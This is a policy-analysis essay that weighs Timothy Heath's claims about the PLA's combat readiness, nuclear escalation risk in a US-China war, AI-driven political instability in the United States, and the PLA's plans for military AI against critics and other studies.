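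Heath's RAND colleagues have studied this danger without him. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, which describes one of their studies, long-range American strikes could help defend Taiwan, but the United States would have to manage them carefully to avoid triggering a nuclear conflict. Another study, introduced in OODA Loop's *RAND Researchers Explore Scenarios for a U.S. Victory in a War*, found only a narrow range of scenarios in which great powers could fight a long war without using nuclear weapons. *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034* (2024), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, quotes the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, who similarly argues that great powers with nuclear weapons can fight a long war only under political constraints.

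These studies weaken Heath's claim that the United States would have a "tremendous advantage" in a long, global war. The better American forces did, the harder Washington might have to work to convince Beijing that losing would not mean the end of the Chinese Communist Party.

Some earlier work was more optimistic. According to *The Sino-US Conflict of 2017* (2016), a blogger's review of a RAND study of war between the two countries, the study described China as unlikely to use nuclear weapons even if it was losing a long and severe war. The reviewer objected that a small chance of nuclear war still deserved more attention. China had far fewer warheads then, and the researchers cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine say its limited nuclear capability kept the risk of escalation low until the 2020s. The larger arsenal now gives a losing Chinese government more options, although using any of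 them could still be suicidal.

Heath may well be right that military weakness makes China's leaders less willing to start a war. But in his Lawfare essay he does not consider what that weakness might lead them to do if a war started anyway, perhaps through a proxy conflict that escalated.

### How AI could cause violence inside the United States

Heath's essay on AGI is about a different kind of violence but reflects the same concern with weakening states. The author note in Small Wars Journal identifies him as the same RAND researcher.

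In the essay, Heath applies Peter Turchin's theory of state breakdown, which builds on the work of the political scientist Jack Goldstone. Turchin attributes breakdown to "popular immiseration," which concerns the bottom 90 percent of earners, and "elite overproduction." Heath reports that about 75 percent of past societies in this situation suffered a political collapse, such as civil war or revolution.

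Heath thinks popular immiseration is already widespread in the United States. The working class has gained little since the 1970s, partly because automation eliminated well-paid industrial jobs, and public trust in government has rarely risen above 20 percent since 2008. Discontented workers have voted and protested but have lacked the money and organization to force change. Educated professionals have both, as well as contacts in government, business and the military, but they have mostly supported automation because it threatened other people's jobs rather than their own.

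In Heath's account, AI could turn some professionals against the state. Those who lose their jobs to it become "counter-elites" and oppose the leaders who backed the technology, with support from workers who were already angry. The counter-elites lead an insurrection, the government tries to suppress it, and the fighting grows into a civil war or a revolution. This could happen before AI reaches general intelligence, because Heath thinks less capable systems might be enough to make large numbers of professionals redundant.

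The early steps rest on better evidence than the later ones. Heath cites a Pew study that found about one in five American jobs highly exposed to AI, with college graduates and high earners the most exposed. But exposure means AI could affect the work, which might make a worker more productive instead of unemployed. People who lose good jobs may also retrain, retire or vote for a different party. The 75 percent figure comes from past societies, few of which would have had modern elections, welfare systems or police forces. Heath says that AGI *could* start a civil war, and his evidence does not support a stronger claim.

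Labor-market data from 2026 can test only whether AI is displacing educated workers on a large scale, not whether those workers are organizing against the government. To support Heath's premise, they would have to show experienced professionals losing their jobs to AI and failing to find comparable ones. Trouble among recent graduates would be weaker evidence, because many graduates were struggling before AI could have been the cause. By Heath's own figure, more than half of American graduates were underemployed even ten years after leaving college, and those who were ten years out in early 2025 had started work long before AI could do much of it.

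Heath sees few good remedies. Generous public services would ease popular discontent, but wealthy people have usually managed to block the taxes to pay for them. The government could create more jobs for graduates, but this would be expensive and might only encourage more people to seek elite careers. China has tried restricting access to college and even high school despite fierce objections from parents, and Heath thinks free societies would be even less willing to accept such limits.

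He does not connect the essay to military competition with China, but it complicates what he and his coauthors wrote in 2021. They expected the more innovative country to gain a decisive advantage if it was also well governed and politically durable. If Heath is right about AGI, the United States could win the technological race but become politically unstable as it adopts the technology. China would also have to cope with displaced graduates, but its government would be more willing to repress them.

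## Where analysts disagree with Heath, and what AI changes

### A war close to China

An analyst can accept most of Heath's criticisms of the PLA and still think it could win a war over Taiwan. The island lies just off China's coast and thousands of miles from the United States. China has thousands of missiles that can hit ships and aircraft around it. China also has more than 400 naval ships, a fleet about a third larger than the American one, according to Ma's (2026) Fortune article, *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. Poorly trained crews would get less out of this equipment but could still do a great deal of damage with it. Heath agrees about the missiles, noting in George Mason University's podcast interview *The Truth Behind Chinese Military With Timothy Heath and John Gordon* (2026) that even Yemeni rebels have used anti-ship missiles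 very effectively.

Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, accepts that the PLA has real shortcomings but not that they make Taiwan safe. He thinks an invasion would be enormously difficult and success far from assured, especially if the United States intervened, but that China may already have a credible way to succeed. Skeptics often point to China's shortage of landing ships, as Heath does, but Shugart replies that they leave out civilian shipping. In exercises, the PLA has launched amphibious armored vehicles directly from modified car ferries. It has also practiced with civilian landing craft, which China has in large numbers.

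On Secrets and Spies, Heath said that China builds the ferries to military standards but uses them every day to make money, "which is really what Beijing cares about." Tirk (2026), a researcher at the China Aerospace Studies Institute of the US military's Air University, gives a military explanation in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, arguing that civilian ships let the PLA prepare for an invasion while spending its own shipbuilding money on large vessels that are also useful elsewhere. The ferries can't show who is right about Beijing's motives, but they weaken any argument that relies on counting the navy's landing ships.

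AI could add to China's advantage near Taiwan by helping the PLA hit moving ships sooner. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, found that PLA writers strongly emphasize speeding up the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Two writers from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, the headquarters responsible for Taiwan, proposed a system that resembles a taxi dispatcher. Software would publish a live list of targets, compare the available weapons and assign the strikes, so commanders would no longer match weapons to targets in advance.

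AI could also make numbers matter more. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing software that lets one person control more than 200 drones. Wang and colleagues also cite a January 2026 report by other RAND researchers, Burdette and colleagues, who hypothesized that AI might give quantity an advantage over quality. If they are right, large numbers of cheap machines might be a better buy than a few expensive ones, and the superior training of American troops would count for less. China leads the world in making cheap drones. There is little evidence for the hypothesis yet. When Wang and colleagues wrote, people in Ukraine still flew most drones by hand, and the drones did not coordinate with one another.

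Heath's main reply is that the war would spread to places where China's missiles could not protect its forces. In the George Mason University interview, he compared the problem to the one American planners faced before the Second World War, when they decided that defending the Philippines against Japan would be too difficult and found another way to win. Heath does not want Washington to give up on Taiwan, but his example is not very comforting for the Taiwanese, since Japan conquered the Philippines and held them for years.

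He also gave the PLA a C and said that in wartime it could dismantle its political controls and learn from experience. That concession weakens his argument about a long war. The Soviet army demoted its commissars and improved only after disastrous defeats, and a long war would give the PLA time to do the same.

### How ready is the PLA?

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study published in November, is based on interviews with military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere. Many had dealt directly with Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land, so the study has first-hand evidence that Heath's document-based work lacks. But they had mostly seen the PLA in peacetime, and most did not want to be named. The authors also deliberately looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies concentrated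 on strengths. Their report is more useful for understanding particular problems than for judging the overall military balance.

Much of the study agrees with Heath. The authors think that shared command between commanders and commissars could cause confusion in combat and slow the PLA's reactions. They describe defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records. They also worry that the party is replacing purged officers with loyal ones instead of able ones. Ma reports that, according to the study, exercises often follow a script, Chinese studies have dismissed some pilot training as "nanny-style," and a single mistake can end an officer's career.

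Other weaknesses the study identifies have less to do with politics, and a military without commissars could share them. China has few overseas bases, limited means of moving troops and supplies over long distances, and poor defenses against submarines. The study also expects the PLA to struggle with "dynamic targeting," which means quickly finding and hitting unplanned targets. Observers interviewed for the study said that China's air force hits stationary targets far better than moving ones. PLA writers want AI to help with this task, so the interviews suggest that their ideas have not yet made much difference to the air force. China's missile units might do better at dynamic targeting.

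Jones and his coauthors reach a different conclusion from Heath. They write that China has improved its operational competence almost across the board and poses a particularly serious threat inside the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. They treat the PLA's weaknesses as openings for the United States to exploit, not as signs that the party never wanted an army that could fight. They also say that any military, including the American one, would face serious trouble in a war with another major power. Heath gives this last point little weight when he compares political and warfighting militaries. The United States has not fought a major power recently either, and Ma notes that many of its ships and aircraft are decades old.

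Heath said on Secrets and Spies that many specialists on the Chinese military had sharply criticized his 2025 paper, while other people had welcomed it as a breath of fresh air. In a detailed rebuttal, Tirk argues that the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, now deals with unrest inside China, which frees the PLA to prepare for war. Heath agrees that the armed police have taken over this work, but he thinks the PLA still helps keep Xi in power in other ways.

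Tirk's best evidence is what the PLA has built. Its training base at Zhurihe has copies of Taiwan's presidential office and foreign ministry, and an air force base has a mock-up of a Taiwanese airfield. Satellite images of an island off China's east coast show ramps where amphibious vehicles could come ashore, roads with obstacles, and a village with trenches and multistory buildings. The air force has also more than doubled the number of its hardened aircraft shelters. These facilities would be of little use against protesters in Chinese cities, and they are hard to reconcile with Heath's claim that the PLA has made little or no preparation for a war over Taiwan.

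Heath answered this kind of argument on Secrets and Spies by challenging his critics to produce evidence that China's leaders seriously intend to start a war. That is a fair reply to claims about what those leaders intend, but not to claims about what they are preparing for.

Tirk is less convincing about commissars. Tirk does offer two useful counterexamples to Heath's picture of the incompetent commissar. Political officers on submarines must earn the same military qualifications as their shipmates, and army company commanders often swap roles with political instructors during exercises. But Tirk also relies on regulations that divide the two officers' duties and on new promotion standards, which show only what the leadership wants. In their 2023 report, Heath and his coauthors declined to count such rules as evidence of improvement. The PLA's former head of political work, Miao Hua, lost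 his seat on the Central Military Commission in 2025, and Tirk says the case may have involved selling promotions.

Tirk's overall assessment is also more cautious than the article's title suggests. The PLA's goals for 2027 include being able to take Taiwan despite American intervention, and Tirk doubts that even Xi expects it to meet them all. According to Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, the Pentagon's latest annual report on China found that the PLA was still making progress toward those goals despite the purges.

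### Can AI make up for inexperience and rigid command?

In January 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. The commission's only remaining members are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) connects the purges to the PLA's enthusiasm for AI. In Lim's view, Xi doesn't fully trust his army's competence, so he removes commanders and hopes that machines will compensate.

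The timing supports only part of this. China had already declared its interest in intelligentized warfare by 2019, so the latest purges cannot explain why the AI program began, though they may have made it more attractive to Xi. *PLA Daily* has also repeatedly said that AI will not replace commanders. Lim searched for key phrases in more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number saying that human commanders have the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number that discussed AI at all rose from 967 to 2,513. Lim acknowledges that these counts measure what the PLA has authorized for print and don't reveal what its officers privately believe.

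AI might supply some of the judgment that PLA officers lack. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may try advanced AI as a remedy for the "Five Incapables." Software could summarize a confusing battle for an officer with no combat experience, suggest plans, and provide opponents for war games.

The officer would still have to know when to reject the software's advice. PLA writers worry that AI will invent facts, make mistakes that people would not think to look for, or trap its users in "information cocoons" where they overlook other explanations. An officer who is bad at judging situations will probably be bad at catching these errors. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that intelligentized operations will succeed or fail depending on the quality of the people who use the AI.

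Wang and colleagues, describing systems from late 2025, consider AI better at identifying targets than at making tactical decisions, which require a reliable understanding of physics, causes and risks. AI has improved a great deal since then and may now be able to do more of the planning than they expected. But the PLA has no recent war of its own to check the plans against.

AI could instead tighten headquarters' control over officers in the field, and the PLA is building the networks for this. In April 2024 it created an Information Support Force to run them. That summer a unit of the force took part in an exercise in Tanzania, where, according to Tirk, it linked command posts to a theater headquarters in China. With such a link, a headquarters can supervise a battalion thousands of miles away and could use AI to process more of the battalion's reports.

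Xi might like such a system, but it would send more decisions to a leadership that has just lost its most experienced officers. It would also depend on communications that an enemy would try to cut, and PLA researchers are still working on problems with bandwidth, delays and interference. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack PLA networks in a war to create uncertainty and set commanders and commissars against each other. If the network failed, officers used to waiting for instructions would have to act without them.

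Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making military AI "politically reliable," although other parts of China's government regulate the politics of AI-generated content. They suggest the PLA may simply assume its systems will be politically reliable. The lack of articles fits Heath's picture of the PLA less well, because a party as worried about loyalty as he describes might have wanted more discussion of the subject, at least in private.

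Bad data could spoil either use of AI. PLA researchers say they have too little real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, and they propose filling the gaps with synthetic data. But synthetic data will reproduce any mistaken assumption about how American forces would behave.

Corruption creates a different problem when it falsifies the data used to train software. If a unit invents maintenance records to hide how often its trucks break down, software trained on those records will predict too few breakdowns and order too few spare parts. Commanders will then believe they have more working trucks than they do. Target recognition should suffer less, because radar and cameras record a ship whether or not the unit falsifies its paperwork.

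Logistics is also where Wang and colleagues found the most reports of PLA units using AI. Army, navy and air force units all say they use it to manage warehouses. The researchers found concepts but no publicized results in PLA publications on faster decisions and cooperating drones, although the university's drone tests suggest that some of the work has moved beyond theory.

Some evidence suggests that the PLA favors AI that looks impressive, as Heath's argument implies. China displayed unmanned forces at a military parade in September 2025, and *People's Daily* listed computer simulations used to rehearse the parade among its examples of intelligentization. Warehouse software is harder to explain as a prestige project. Chinese media may report on warehouses because they are less secret than weapons. If so, the public record would make the PLA's use of AI in combat look less advanced than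 it is.

### What public documents can show

Secrecy also affects one of Heath's boldest claims, that open PLA research on how to defeat US forces "does not appear to exist." In his January paper (RAND, 2025), he also doubted that any classified plan was detailed, partly because no rumors of one had reached the American or Taiwanese press.

The PLA has studied how Americans fight, as its textbook's timings of US strikes show. Cozad and colleagues also describe the naval writers' proposals for targeting a dispersed American fleet. These proposals are research on how to defeat US forces, though not a plan for a whole war.

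Tirk lists similar work on Taiwan. A 2006 PLA textbook, *Science of Campaigns*, outlines a joint landing on an island. Other books cover the military geography of the Taiwan Strait (2013) and landing operations at ports (2015). Tirk cites no open study that combines these subjects into a plan for beating the United States and occupying Taiwan, so Heath may be right that no such study is public. But the PLA has published much more of the groundwork than his wording suggests.

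The 2023 report gives Heath some support. Cozad and colleagues found no obvious Chinese equivalent of "net assessment," the process by which the Pentagon compares its own strength with a rival's. They also found the PLA's assessments of itself extremely comprehensive, but an army can know its own faults well and still have a poor idea of how it would do against a particular enemy.

Gaps in the public record are hard to interpret because, according to Tirk, PLA academic writing has become less forthright and harder for foreigners to obtain. Fewer open studies of Taiwan could therefore mean more secrecy instead of less planning. The same uncertainty applies to AI. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors pay little attention to escalation or to AI that escapes human control, both common subjects in Western research. Officers may have overlooked these dangers, or they may not be free to publish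 on them.

Wang and colleagues suggest watching what the PLA does as well as what it writes. Its purchasing contracts can show which AI systems it wants, and transfers of personnel to civilian AI projects would suggest it was trying to train better users. Unscripted exercises could show whether officers can work with the technology under pressure.
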